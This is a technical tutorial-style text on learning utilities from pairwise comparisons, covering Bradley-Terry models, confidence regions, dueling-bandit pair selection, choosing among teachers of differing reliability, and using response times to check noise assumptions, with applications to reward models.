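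Duffield and colleagues handle thousands of players by keeping a separate belief for each one and updating only the two who played. The Glicko rating system, one of the methods in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025), is a simple version that stores a rating and a standard deviation per player. Separate beliefs take little computation but discard information. An answer about Application and Benchmark is mainly evidence about the gap between their utilities, so it makes the learner's estimates of the two correlated. If the learner drops this correlation after every answer and compares only these two types, its uncertainty about both utilities eventually shrinks to zero, even though the comparisons measure only the gap. Its estimates of how either type compares with Theory would then be overconfident.

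### When there are too many items to list

A language model rarely produces the same response twice, so a learner cannot store one utility per response. Instead, the learner usually describes each item by a vector x of d numerical features and assumes that the item's utility is a weighted sum of them. The vector θ (theta) contains the weights, already multiplied by the teacher's β. If z is the first item's feature vector minus the second's, the log-odds that the teacher chooses the first item are z·θ. The list of three paper types is a special case with one feature per type.

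Every answer now provides information about all items that share the features, including items that no teacher has seen. The compared pairs no longer have to link all the items, but their difference vectors must cover every direction in which the utilities of interest can vary. The features must be known and fixed. Li and colleagues use 4,096 features per response, taken from the last layer of a language model. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) uses features of whole trajectories, such as the movements of a simulated robot. If the features omit something the teacher cares about, more answers will not correct the resulting error.

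The gradient step becomes θ ← θ + η(y − p)z, where y is 1 if the teacher picked the first item and 0 otherwise. It uses the same step size in every direction, whether the learner has seen ten answers about a feature or ten thousand. The one-pass method of Li and colleagues corrects this with a d × d matrix H, which records how much the answers have revealed in each direction. H starts as λ times the identity matrix, where λ is now a constant called the regulariser. After each answer, the method carries out three operations:

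1. Set A = H + ηp(1 − p)zzᵀ and move the weights to θ + ηA⁻¹(y − p)z.
2. If the new weights are longer than a limit S, replace them with the closest weights within the limit, measuring distance with A.
3. Recalculate p from the new weights and add p(1 − p)zzᵀ to H.

The matrix zzᵀ contains the products of all pairs of entries of z. Multiplying by A⁻¹ makes the step smaller in directions that earlier answers have covered and larger elsewhere, much as a Bayesian update would. The learner can then discard the answer. The computation per answer does not grow with the number of answers, but it can still be large. With 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar update takes about d³ operations, where d is the number of features, or about 69 billion in this case.

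Li and colleagues tested their method by training a reward model on 6,400 comparisons.

| Fitting method | Choice of questions | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Random | 69.5% | 4,876 s |
| One-pass | Random | 69.0% | 1,456 s |
| Maximum likelihood | Most uncertain | 69.8% | 4,982 s |
| One-pass | Most uncertain | 70.4% | 1,489 s |

The one-pass method took less than a third of the time. Its accuracy was 0.5 points lower with random questions and 0.6 points higher with the most uncertain ones, but both differences are about as large as the reported variation of 0.3 to 0.6 points. Unlike the method in the theorem, the program approximated the matrix calculations, and it used a learning rate η of 0.001, whereas the theorem requires η above 1. The theorem's constants would make learning very slow. With one feature of size at most 1 and S = 5, λ is about 4,500, while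 each answer adds at most 1 to H, so the first answer could move the weight by at most 0.0014.

### Confidence regions

The learner also needs to know how far its weights may be from the truth. The starting point is a matrix of the compared differences,

V = λI + Σ zzᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over all questions so far. The confidence region is an ellipsoid around the estimate, containing every θ′ for which (θ′ − θ)ᵀV(θ′ − θ) is at most r². It is narrow in directions with many comparisons and long in directions with few. For any combination of weights c·θ, the ellipsoid allows an error of up to r√(cᵀV⁻¹c).

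In the conference example, the two unknowns can be the log-odds of Application over Theory and of Benchmark over Theory. A comparison of Application with Benchmark has z = (1, −1), and a comparison of Benchmark with Theory has z = (0, 1). After 100 of each, leaving out the small λ, the square root is 0.10 for the gap in each of these comparisons and 0.14 for the gap between Application and Theory. It is 0.06 for the difference between ICLR and ICML, where c = (0.6, −0.8). The recommender can therefore identify the better conference before it has estimated the individual gaps as precisely.

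Textbook standard errors use the same geometry with each question weighted by p(1 − p), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. They assume that the questions do not depend on the answers, which is false for a learner that uses earlier answers to choose the next question. Suppose the learner compares many paper types with a reference type, ten times each, and all of them are exactly as good as the reference. It stops asking about the types that win fewer than five times and compares the others another 90 times. The dropped types keep their low shares of wins, while the shares of the others move back towards one half. The average share across all types is then 0.445 instead of 0.5.

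A valid bound can still use the fact that, given everything that came before, the next answer exceeds its true probability by zero on average. This holds however the learner picks the question. A likelihood ratio shows how this helps. Suppose Application papers are worth 8, and after each answer the learner multiplies a running total by the probability of that answer if they were worth 6, divided by its probability if they are worth 8. The average factor for a comparison with Benchmark is

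0.818 × (0.622/0.818) + 0.182 × (0.378/0.182) = 1.

The same cancellation happens for every other question, so if the total starts at 1, its expected value stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. A learner can therefore discard a candidate once another makes the answers 20 times as probable. With two candidates, it will wrongly discard the true one at most 5% of the time, whatever it asks and whenever it stops. Ruling out a utility of 6 for Professor 4 would take about 33 answers on average, compared with 194 by Hoeffding's formula.

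Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, extend this idea to all possible weights by averaging over many alternatives. The resulting bound is self-normalised, which means that it measures the accumulated errors with V, a matrix built from the same questions. It holds for all numbers of answers at once, with failure probability δ. For a maximum-likelihood fit with a penalty on large weights, the radius after n answers is

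r = (1/κ) × [½√(d ln(1 + 4L²n/(λd)) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + S√λ].

L is the largest length of a feature vector, S is the largest length of the true weight vector, and κ (kappa) is the smallest slope of the link function over all permitted pairs. With the 200 answers above, λ = L = 1, S = 5 and δ = 0.05, the square bracket is 7.1. Without the factor 1/κ, the error for the log-odds of Application over Benchmark would be ±0.7. But 1/κ is about 22,000, so the error is ±15,600, while the true log-odds value is 1.5.

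Bayesian probabilities need no correction for how the learner chooses questions, because the rule it uses affects every candidate equally. But a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value 95% of the time only on average over the prior, and may do so less often for particular utilities.

### The cost of lopsided comparisons

The slope of the link function at probability p is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.149 for Professor 4's choice between Application and Benchmark, and 0.028 for the choice between Application and Theory. Each answer gives less information when the slope is smaller, so log-odds are hard to estimate for lopsided pairs. A worst-case bound uses the smallest allowed slope for every comparison.

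If β is 1 and utilities lie between −S and S, gaps can reach 2S. The inverse of the slope at that gap is

2 + e^(2S) + e^(−2S).

This is about 10 for S = 1 and 400 for S = 3. At S = 5 it exceeds 22,000 (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*).

Papers define κ in two ways. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee define it as the smallest slope, so a small κ means a hard problem. Li and colleagues, Macuglia and colleagues, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues define it as the largest inverse slope, so a large κ means a hard problem. The following paragraphs use the second definition, under which a factor of 1/κ from the first becomes a factor of κ.

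The relevant gap is the utility gap multiplied by β, so a more reliable teacher makes the constant κ larger. For the three paper types, κ is 35 with Professor 4 and about 10^152 with Professor 3. The second value partly reflects a real limitation, since Professor 3's answers reveal almost nothing about the sizes of the gaps. But it also makes the bound useless for questions that Professor 3 can settle easily, such as which paper type is better.

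Newer methods reduce the dependence on κ by giving each comparison its own slope, as the one-pass method does in its matrix H. Li and colleagues prove that the radius measured with H no longer contains κ. Converting the result back to V introduces a factor of √κ, which is about 150 at S = 5, compared with a factor of 22,000 in the maximum likelihood bound they use for comparison.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues instead keep every utility function whose total loss on the past answers is close to the smallest achievable loss. In their bound on regret, κ appears only in a term that becomes less important as answers accumulate. The main term depends on the slope at the best choice, because a learner that finds good items ends up comparing them with each other, and such pairs are nearly even. This does not help in the basic hidden-utility bandit, where a fixed random rule picks the pairs and lopsided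 ones keep appearing. The proven constants are also large. At S = 5, and with only two candidates, their rule would need about 46,000 of Professor 4's answers to rule out a utility of 6 for Application, while the likelihood ratio needs 33.

### The bound the learner must know in advance

All these guarantees rely on a limit that does not come from the answers. Zhang and colleagues state that S must be "known to the learner", and their program takes it as an input. Macuglia and colleagues assume known limits on both the features and the weights, and the cap M has the same role in the analysis of the Elo rule.

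If the learner's guessed limit is too small, the true weights lie outside the region it searches. Suppose it assumes that the log-odds scale runs from −1 to 1, so that no gap exceeds 2. If it refits within those limits to unlimited answers from Professor 4 about all three pairs, Application ends up at 1, Benchmark at 0.16 and Theory at −1. Dividing by β gives a gap of 4 between Application and Theory instead of 7, and more answers will not change it. The confidence region keeps shrinking, but its guarantee no longer holds. A Bayesian grid has the same weakness because its highest value is also a limit. If Application were worth 12, the grid in the example above would put almost all its probability on 10.

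Too large a guess leaves the guarantee valid but makes it less useful. The table applies Zhang and colleagues' formulas to a single unknown log-odds after 1,000 answers, at 95% confidence.

| Assumed S | Step size η | Regulariser λ | Smallest possible half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 28 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 6 | 84 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 11 | 165 | 12.7 |

When S is 5 or 10, the interval after 1,000 answers is wider than the range the learner assumed at the start, so the bound adds no information. If the two options were equally likely to be chosen and the number of questions were fixed in advance, the textbook interval would be ±0.12.

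The answers can only partly replace this knowledge, because they set no upper limit on the log-odds of a pair that one item always wins. The anchors from earlier sections can supply a limit. For example, with Professor 4's β of 0.5 and a utility range of 1 to 8, no log-odds can exceed 3.5. Without such an anchor, the recommender can still check whether the estimates stay at the edge of the permitted region as answers accumulate. If they do, the guess was probably too small, but the estimates show no comparable sign when the guess is too large.

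## Choosing which pair to compare and which teacher to ask

The methods so far take the questions as given. A learner that chooses its own questions can learn from far fewer answers, because some comparisons contain thousands of times more information than others.

### The information in one answer

Suppose a teacher with rationality β compares two items and picks the better one with probability p. If the learner raises its estimate of the utility gap slightly, the log-probability of that pick rises at a rate of β(1 − p), and the log-probability of the opposite pick falls at a rate of βp. These rates measure how strongly each answer counts as evidence for a larger or smaller gap. Their average square is

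p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p).

Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information of an answer. It adds up over independent answers, and the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

For a fixed teacher, β is constant and p(1 − p) is largest for evenly matched items, so the learner gets the most information per answer from near-even pairs. An answer from Professor 4 comparing Application with Benchmark contains 0.037 units of information about their gap of 3, while one comparing Application with Theory contains only 0.007 about their gap of 7. The recommender would therefore need about five times as many answers to measure the larger gap with the same standard error.

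The best questions also depend on which quantity the learner is estimating. ICLR's expected utility exceeds ICML's by 1, which is 0.6 times the Application-Benchmark gap minus 0.2 times the Benchmark-Theory gap. To estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.5, the recommender needs about 130 of Professor 4's answers if it picks pairs at random, but only 75 if 72% of its questions compare Application with Benchmark and the rest compare Benchmark with Theory.

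### Why the most reliable teacher may be the wrong one

For a fixed pair, a larger β has two opposite effects. The teacher's choices respond more sharply to the gap, which raises β², but mistakes become rarer, which lowers p(1 − p). Let x be β times the gap, which is the log-odds of a correct answer. To measure the gap with a standard error of a fraction ε of its size, the learner needs

n = 1 / (ε² x² p(1 − p)).

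The number is smallest where x × tanh(x/2) = 2, which gives x = 2.4, or about 92% correct answers. This is the same as for estimating β from a known gap. The table shows the formula's results for the professors and two hypothetical teachers, using the gap of 7 between Application and Theory and an error of 10%.

| Teacher | β | β × gap | Correct answers | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor 2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 51.7% | 82,000 |
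| Best possible | 0.34 | 2.4 | 91.7% | 228 |
| Professor 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 97.1% | 287 |
| More reliable | 1 | 7 | 99.9% | 2,242 |
| Professor 3 | 50 | 350 | 100% | about 10^149 |

The formula is an approximation for large samples, and Professor 4 would make only about eight mistakes in 287 answers, so the recommender would probably need 300 to 350. A teacher doesn't have to be close to the optimum, because the recommender needs at most about twice the minimum number of answers from anyone who is right between 75% and 99% of the time.

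Freedman and colleagues remark that asking the noisy Professor 2 will sometimes be more informative than asking the more rational Professor 3, because the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of a gap. The principle is correct and applies to a moderately noisy teacher such as Professor 4, but Professor 2 is too noisy to be a good example. The paper's experiments last 1,000 steps, and even 1,000 answers from Professor 2 about one pair would leave a standard error of 6.3 on a gap of 7. Professor 3 reveals nothing about the size of the gap but settles the order with one answer, whereas Professor 2 would need about 6,000 answers to do so by Hoeffding's formula.

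If the only available teacher is too reliable for a wide gap, the learner can split the gap into steps. Suppose two items are 10 apart in log-odds. Measuring that distance directly with a standard error of 1 takes about 22,000 answers. Using three intermediate items spaced 2.5 apart reduces the total to about 230, divided evenly among the four steps. The best step is again 2.4, because the same function determines both results.

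### Value of information

These calculations require the gap, which is what the learner is trying to find. It has to work with its current beliefs instead. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, choose the teacher whose next answer should improve those beliefs most. Their learner knows every teacher's β and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a pair of items at random.
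2. For each teacher, work out how the learner's beliefs would change after either answer, and average the resulting error over both answers, weighted by their predicted probabilities.
3. Ask the teacher with the lowest expected error.
4. Update the beliefs by Bayes' rule, and stop once their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falls below a threshold.

The paper measures error as either expected squared error, which is twice the expected variance of the updated beliefs, or expected log loss, which is their expected entropy. Barnett and colleagues reject a third measure from earlier work, which measures how much of the unnormalised belief distribution an answer removes. A larger β always removes more, even when the remaining beliefs are no more accurate.

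The choice of teacher changes with the learner's beliefs, as the following calculation shows. The recommender knows that Benchmark papers are worth 5 and considers several equally likely values for Application papers.

| Possible values of Application | Variance now | After asking Professor 2 | After asking Professor 3 | After asking Professor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 5.56 |
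| 6, 8, 10 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.42 |

The recommender should first ask Professor 3, whose choice reveals whether Application is above or below 5. If Professor 3 picks Application, its value can only be 6, 8 or 10. Professor 3 would pick Application again in all three cases, so the recommender should ask Professor 4 next. The recommender never benefits from asking Professor 2.

Barnett and colleagues report that their method does better than always asking the most rational teacher. They also prove that the beliefs converge to the true weights for teachers with positive, finite β. That result can't hold for the version of their model with one feature per item, because adding a constant to every weight doesn't change how likely any answer is.

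The method looks only one answer ahead. Freedman and colleagues describe it as an approximation to their own planner, which simulates sequences of several actions. The difference matters most when the learner values an answer by whether it improves a decision. Suppose the recommender assigns a 95% probability to Application papers being worth 8 and 5% to their being worth 2. It currently recommends ICLR, and a single vote for Benchmark from Professor 4 would not change that, so a learner that looks one step ahead would give the question no value and never ask it. But two votes for Benchmark would lower the probability of 8 from 95% to 49% and make ICML the better choice. Asking twice raises the expected utility of each later recommendation by 0.055. Barnett and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the accuracy of beliefs instead of decisions, but their learner may ask about distinctions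 that don't affect any decision.

Freedman and colleagues also tested their planner with and without the ability to choose the teacher, on 20 versions of the conference problem with 25 runs each. The planner earned more utility when it could choose. When the program assigned a random professor to each question, the planner typically failed to identify the best conference. With these three professors, a random one gives the correct answer only about two thirds of the time. The experiment shows the benefit of avoiding useless teachers, but not that asking a noisy one ever helped.

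### Rules for choosing the pair

The best-known rules for choosing pairs come from dueling bandits, where regret in each round is the utility of the best item minus the average utility of the two shown. A good rule must therefore select informative pairs without showing poor items too often.

Double Thompson sampling, which Wu and Liu proposed in 2016, chooses pairs by random draws. *DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for the Bradley-Terry model. The learner draws a complete set of utilities from its current beliefs and selects the item with the highest utility. It repeats this with a second, independent draw, compares the two selected items and updates its beliefs. Each item is therefore selected in proportion to the probability that it is the best.

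The two draws often select the same item. If three items have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% of being best, this happens 55.5% of the time. Comparing an item with itself gives no information, because both answers are equally likely whatever the utilities are. In a dueling bandit, such a round may still be useful, since showing the best item twice causes no regret. If each answer costs money, the learner should redraw until the items differ.

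Karlekar and colleagues use a modified form of the rule to improve a language model's answers to maths and programming problems. The model writes several solutions and also judges which of two is better. The program draws one utility per solution and pairs the solutions with the highest draws. It stops comparing a solution once the upper end of that solution's confidence interval falls below the lower end of another's. The system reached 94% accuracy on MathBench, a set of maths questions, 20 percentage points above the strongest alternative. But the system also writes new solutions based on the best old ones, so this result does not isolate the benefit of choosing pairs well.

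MaxInP, a rule that Saha published in 2021, uses the confidence ellipsoid from the previous section. Deb and colleagues describe it in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*:

1. Fit the weights to all answers so far.
2. Keep every item that could still be the best, which means that the ellipsoid does not show any other item to be better.
3. Among these, compare the two items whose utility gap is most uncertain.

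Suppose the recommender has compared Application with Benchmark and Benchmark with Theory 100 times each. The ellipsoid is widest for Application and Theory, so the rule compares them next unless it has already excluded one of them, and with the proven radius it would not have excluded anything. But this pair is the most lopsided of the three, which the rule does not take into account. Multiplying p(1 − p) by the squared standard error of the log-odds gives 0.0046 for this pair and 0.010 for each of the other two, so another answer about Application and Theory would be less than half as informative as one about either of the other pairs.

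MaxInP may also show a user two poor items. Deb and colleagues therefore add a trusted baseline item and require the better items from each pair, totaled over the rounds, to do nearly as well as the baseline. If showing the most uncertain pair might break this requirement, their algorithm shows the baseline with an informative partner instead. Showing the baseline twice would be equally safe, but the learner would then learn nothing in the rounds when it was too uncertain to explore. In their simulations, their algorithm met the requirement in every round, while the unconstrained version broke it early in nearly all settings.

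GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, chooses both items in one step. It picks the pair with the largest value of

estimated utility of i + estimated utility of j + uncertainty about their gap.

The last term is the most that any two utility functions that still fit the answers disagree about the gap. Suppose the estimates, in log-odds, are 3.5 for Application, 2 for Benchmark and 0 for Theory. The uncertainty is 3 for the pair Application and Theory, and 2 for each of the other two pairs.

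| Pair | Sum of estimates | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and Benchmark | 5.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Application and Application | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Application and Theory | 3.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Benchmark and Theory | 2 | 2 | 4 |

GINOP compares Application with Benchmark until the uncertainty about the gap between them falls below 1.5, then shows Application twice instead. By then every utility function that fits the answers ranks Application first. That is enough for a dueling bandit, but the recommender also needs to learn the sizes of the gaps.

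### What the regret bounds promise

For utilities that are weighted sums of d features, Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that GINOP's regret after T rounds is at most of the order

2d√T + κd³.

The constant κ is the largest inverse slope of the link function, about 22,000 if utilities can range from −5 to 5. According to the paper, the earlier bounds for MaxInP and a related Thompson sampling method are of order κd√T. No algorithm can do better than order d√T, the same rate as for learners that observe rewards directly. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards.

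This is true of the long-run growth of regret, because the main term contains no κ. But the second term can dominate for a very long time. With ten features and κ = 22,000, it is 22 million, and the main term overtakes it only after about 10^12 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. GINOP's bound becomes smaller than the earlier ones after about 10,000 rounds, but a learner can't lose more than 10 per round, so the bound is uninformative until about 2 million rounds.

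The claim also applies to finding good items, not to measuring utilities. Direct rewards with constant noise let a learner estimate a poor item's utility as accurately as a good one's, but comparisons don't if the poor item almost always loses.

In simulations with 30 items, 2,000 rounds and 20 runs per method, GINOP had lower regret than MaxInP and two other rules when utilities had ten features. It also did better than most competitors on two more complicated kinds of utility. The worst-case bound is too loose to explain these results over so few rounds.

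### Six rules in simulation

Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, 2026) compared six ways to choose pairs when the goal is a full ranking instead of a single winner. They had school assessment in mind, where teachers compare two essays instead of marking each one. They simulated 5 to 25 essays with 5 to 30 comparisons per essay and ran each combination 50 times. Essay quality had a standard deviation of 15, and the noise in each judged performance ranged from almost zero to 10.

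One rule chose pairs at random, and another avoided repeating pairs. The entropy rule picked the pair whose winner was hardest to predict. The other three picked pairs by the expected effect of the next answer. One maximized the expected change in the ranking, another the expected reduction in the uncertainty of ranks, and the third the expected increase in the separation between essays relative to their uncertainty.

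The entropy rule produced the most accurate rankings at noise levels up to 5, and the separation rule did best at a noise level of 10. The table shows the median share of essay pairs ranked in the wrong order for 10 essays and 100 comparisons.

| Noise | Entropy rule | Separation rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 9% | 7% |

Ten essays form 45 pairs, so the difference at the highest noise level is one pair. Looking ahead did not always improve the results either. At a noise level of 5, the rule that looked ahead to the uncertainty of ranks performed worst of the six.

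Jayasinghe and colleagues attribute the entropy rule's weakness at high noise to unreliable answers. The rule doesn't distinguish between pairs whose winner is hard to predict because the learner knows too little and pairs whose items are nearly equal. Expected information gain does. It is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the utilities. Suppose the learner knows that one pair has a utility gap of zero and believes that another pair's gap is equally likely to be 3 or −3. Professor 4's answer is equally unpredictable for both, but the expected gain is zero for the first pair and 0.31 bits for the second. Choosing the teacher with the lowest expected log loss, as Barnett and colleagues do, also maximises information gain.

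In another test, Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of the answers with coin tosses at a noise level of 5 and found almost no loss of accuracy in the ranking. They suggest that this could save costly human judgments. But a coin toss contains no information, so the learner could ask 30% fewer questions instead. The tosses would also distort the estimated gaps between utilities. If they replaced 30% of Professor 4's answers, the log-odds of Application over Benchmark would fall from 1.5 to 0.96, and those of Benchmark over Theory from 2 to 1.19.

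### Settling too early

A rule that always picks the most promising question may never pick some of the others. With 15 essays and 450 comparisons, the entropy rule selected only 49% of the possible pairs and the separation rule about 66%. The paper's convergence theorem requires every pair to keep appearing, so it doesn't apply to these rules. The usual remedy is to pick a random pair some of the time. Using random pairs for 20% of questions raised coverage to 72% and 81% respectively, but did not make the final rankings more accurate.

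This is unsurprising because the simulated answers followed the Bradley-Terry model, which only requires the compared pairs to link the items. The untested pairs matter if the teacher does not follow the model, because the learner would have no data showing the discrepancy.

Neglecting an item altogether is more serious. If early mistakes lead a learner using double Thompson sampling to give the best item only a 1% chance of being best, that item appears in about one comparison in 50, so the learner corrects itself slowly, and if it has excluded the item, it never corrects the mistake. Karlekar and colleagues have a language model write the next batch of solutions from earlier ones, and they reduce this risk for new solutions by including some recent, still uncertain ones among those the model works from.

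### Questions that people cannot answer well

The formula β²p(1 − p) assumes that a teacher's β is the same for every question. But a person who has to weigh several features at once may ignore some of them, so their answer contains no information about those features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models this by giving each feature its own β, which is zero if the person ignores that feature.

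One study examined how people teach a robot arm to carry things, for example a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people tend to neglect some objectives. The program identifies the neglected features, discards what it inferred about them, and selects comparison questions by expected information gain. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In simulations, discarding the misleading inferences improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method.

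Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions: the corrected starting beliefs alone, the instruction alone, both, and neither. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together than separately. Participants also found the questions easier with the instruction. The program received the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test the effect of errors in that list.

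If people consider only the feature they are directed to, their answers don't show how to weigh it against the others. In simulations where the demonstrator had neglected one feature, the instruction helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the learner becomes less uncertain, but they have not yet tested when to do so.

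## Checking the model of the teacher's errors

The calculations so far depend heavily on the assumption that the link function is logistic. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains that the learner cannot tell from preference probabilities which of two items has the higher utility unless it assumes something about the teacher's errors, however many answers it collects.

Suppose the difference a professor feels between two papers varies from day to day, and the professor picks whichever paper feels better that day. The utility gap is the average felt difference, and the noise is the variation around it. If the felt difference is +1 with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3, the professor picks the first paper 70% of the time. But the average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the second paper has the higher utility. A professor who feels +1 with probability 0.7 and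 −1 with probability 0.3 also picks the first paper 70% of the time, but the average is +0.4, so the first paper has the higher utility.

Lopsided noise of this kind can arise naturally. In an example from the paper, a person whose appetite for risk varies chooses between one unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 units. The person picks the gamble only 40% of the time, but its average utility is 0.05 higher because they strongly prefer it whenever they pick it.

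Defining the utility gap as the median felt difference would remove the problem, since the median is positive exactly when the first item wins most comparisons. But the median gaps from A to B and from B to C need not sum to the median gap from A to C, and a recommender needs averages to maximize total utility over many days.

### What each assumption adds

Suppose Professor 4 compares Application with Theory and Benchmark with Theory, but never Application with Benchmark. The recommender knows the exact probabilities for both comparisons, 0.971 and 0.881. The table adds one assumption at a time.

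| Assumption about the noise | What the answers reveal | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Any order fits |
| Symmetric around the gap for each pair | Order within each compared pair | Application and Benchmark are both above Theory |
| Same symmetric distribution for all pairs | Order of items compared with a common third item | Application is above Benchmark |
| Known distribution, so a known link function | Ratios between gaps | The Application-Benchmark gap is 3/4 of the Benchmark-Theory gap |

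A symmetric felt difference is positive more than half the time exactly when its average is positive, so symmetry is enough to determine the order within a pair. Comparing the two winners requires a further assumption, because Benchmark might be better than Application but harder to compare with Theory, which would make the professor err more often. Assuming that the noise has the same distribution in both comparisons rules this out.

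The recommender needs the last row to choose a conference. If the noise distribution were common but unknown, the recommender could infer only that the Application-Benchmark gap is smaller than the Benchmark-Theory gap, even if it knew all three probabilities. ICLR is better than ICML if the first gap is more than a third of the second, so either conference could be the right choice.

### Response times

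People usually answer faster when they feel a larger difference between two options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that this pattern can replace some assumptions about noise. They assume that response time falls as the felt difference grows, but don't specify how quickly.

Let p be the probability that the teacher picks x over y. Let F_x(t) be the share of choices of x that take at most t seconds, and F_y(t) the same share for y. Their main theorem states that x has at least as high a utility as y if, for every t,

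F_y(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_x(t).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that, for any time limit the learner sets, the answers given within that limit must include at least as many choices of x as of y.

An answer within t seconds means that the felt difference D was larger than some size v. The condition therefore requires that, for every v, a felt difference above +v is at least as likely as one below −v. The average felt difference is

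∫ [P(D > v) − P(D < −v)] dv, with v running from zero to infinity,

so it cannot be negative if the condition holds.

In the first example, suppose the professor takes one second when the felt difference is −4 and four seconds when it is +1. All answers within two seconds favour the second paper, so the condition fails for the first. It also fails for the second paper, which wins only 30% of all answers. The learner therefore draws no conclusion, whereas one that assumed symmetric noise would have wrongly ranked the first paper higher. The condition can never favour an item that loses most comparisons, because it must also hold for very long time limits. This test can therefore confirm a majority or cast doubt on it, but cannot overturn it.

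If the noise is symmetric, the condition always holds for the better item, so with unlimited data a learner loses nothing by using the condition instead of the logistic model. For example, if Professor 4's felt differences follow a logistic distribution, the professor chooses Application over Benchmark at odds of 4.5 to 1 overall and about 20 to 1 among the fastest answers. With limited data the condition is harder to check, because it depends on those few fast answers, some of which may be careless clicks.

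If the noise has the same distribution for every pair, response times can also predict the choice probability for a pair that the teacher has never compared, without a known link function. For Application and Benchmark, the recommender finds the time by which the professor has made 1/(2 × 0.881) = 56.8% of the choices of Benchmark over Theory. Half of all answers about that pair are choices of Benchmark made within this time, so the time corresponds to a felt difference equal to the Benchmark-Theory gap. The recommender then multiplies 0.971 by the share of choices of Application over Theory that are at least as fast. If that share is 84.2%, the prediction is 0.818, the same as under the logistic model. A different share would be evidence against the logistic curve or against the assumption about response times.

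Laboratory data support the basic regularity that people respond faster when the options differ more. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The average response time was 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. One response time contained 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while one choice contained 0.0001 bits. Both amounts are small, so a learner would need many response times.

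Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, a paper released in December 2025, apply the idea to reward models, for which most pairs receive too few answers to estimate a probability. Their method has four steps:

1. Group the comparisons by annotator, because some people are faster than others.
2. Sort each group from the fastest answer to the slowest.
3. Add a dummy entry with a gap of zero at the end.
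4. Adjust the reward model to make this order of gaps as probable as possible.

The method calculates the probability of an order by filling one place at a time. Each remaining entry's chance of taking the next place is proportional to the exponential of its predicted gap. With two comparisons, the order has probability 0.32 if the model predicts a gap of 1 for the faster answer and 0.5 for the slower, and 0.22 if it swaps those gaps. With one comparison per group, the method is the same as fitting the Bradley-Terry model.

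In simulations, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model's results with 61% to 83% of the data. The simulated response times were designed to depend on the utility gaps, so these results show that the method can use this relationship, but not that it exists in real annotators' response times. On MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 crowdworkers, response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this is because the workers also had to spend time explaining and categorising their choices.

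Agreement among the four annotators of each pair worked better as a measure of preference strength. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model, and matched that model's result with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several answers about each pair. Response times remain promising for simple tasks but have not yet been shown to help with annotating AI responses.

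### Estimating the link function

With many items, a learner can estimate the link function along with the utilities. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, starts from an ordinary logistic fit, sorts the compared pairs by their fitted gaps, and replaces the logistic curve with the best-fitting curve that never falls. Wherever a wider gap has a lower win rate than a narrower one, the method averages the two rates. For example, win rates of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 at gaps of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.6, 0.75 and 0.75. The method then refits the utilities with the new curve and can repeat both steps.

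Each round fits the existing data at least as well as the last, but too many rounds make predictions worse. One round was best in most simulations, and Yamasaki recommends using held-out data to choose the number of rounds. On a season of tennis matches with 457 players, the method improved predictions over a wide range of training set sizes. For football and baseball leagues with 20 and 30 teams, it improved predictions only when training data were scarce, probably by reducing overfitting rather than by producing a more accurate curve.

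The estimated curve has flat stretches, where gaps of different sizes correspond to the same probability. A flat stretch around one half produces ties, which is reasonable when the data don't determine the order. But a recommender that needs the sizes of gaps can't recover them from a flat stretch. Having more items helps. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a complete ranking of the utility gaps determines the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

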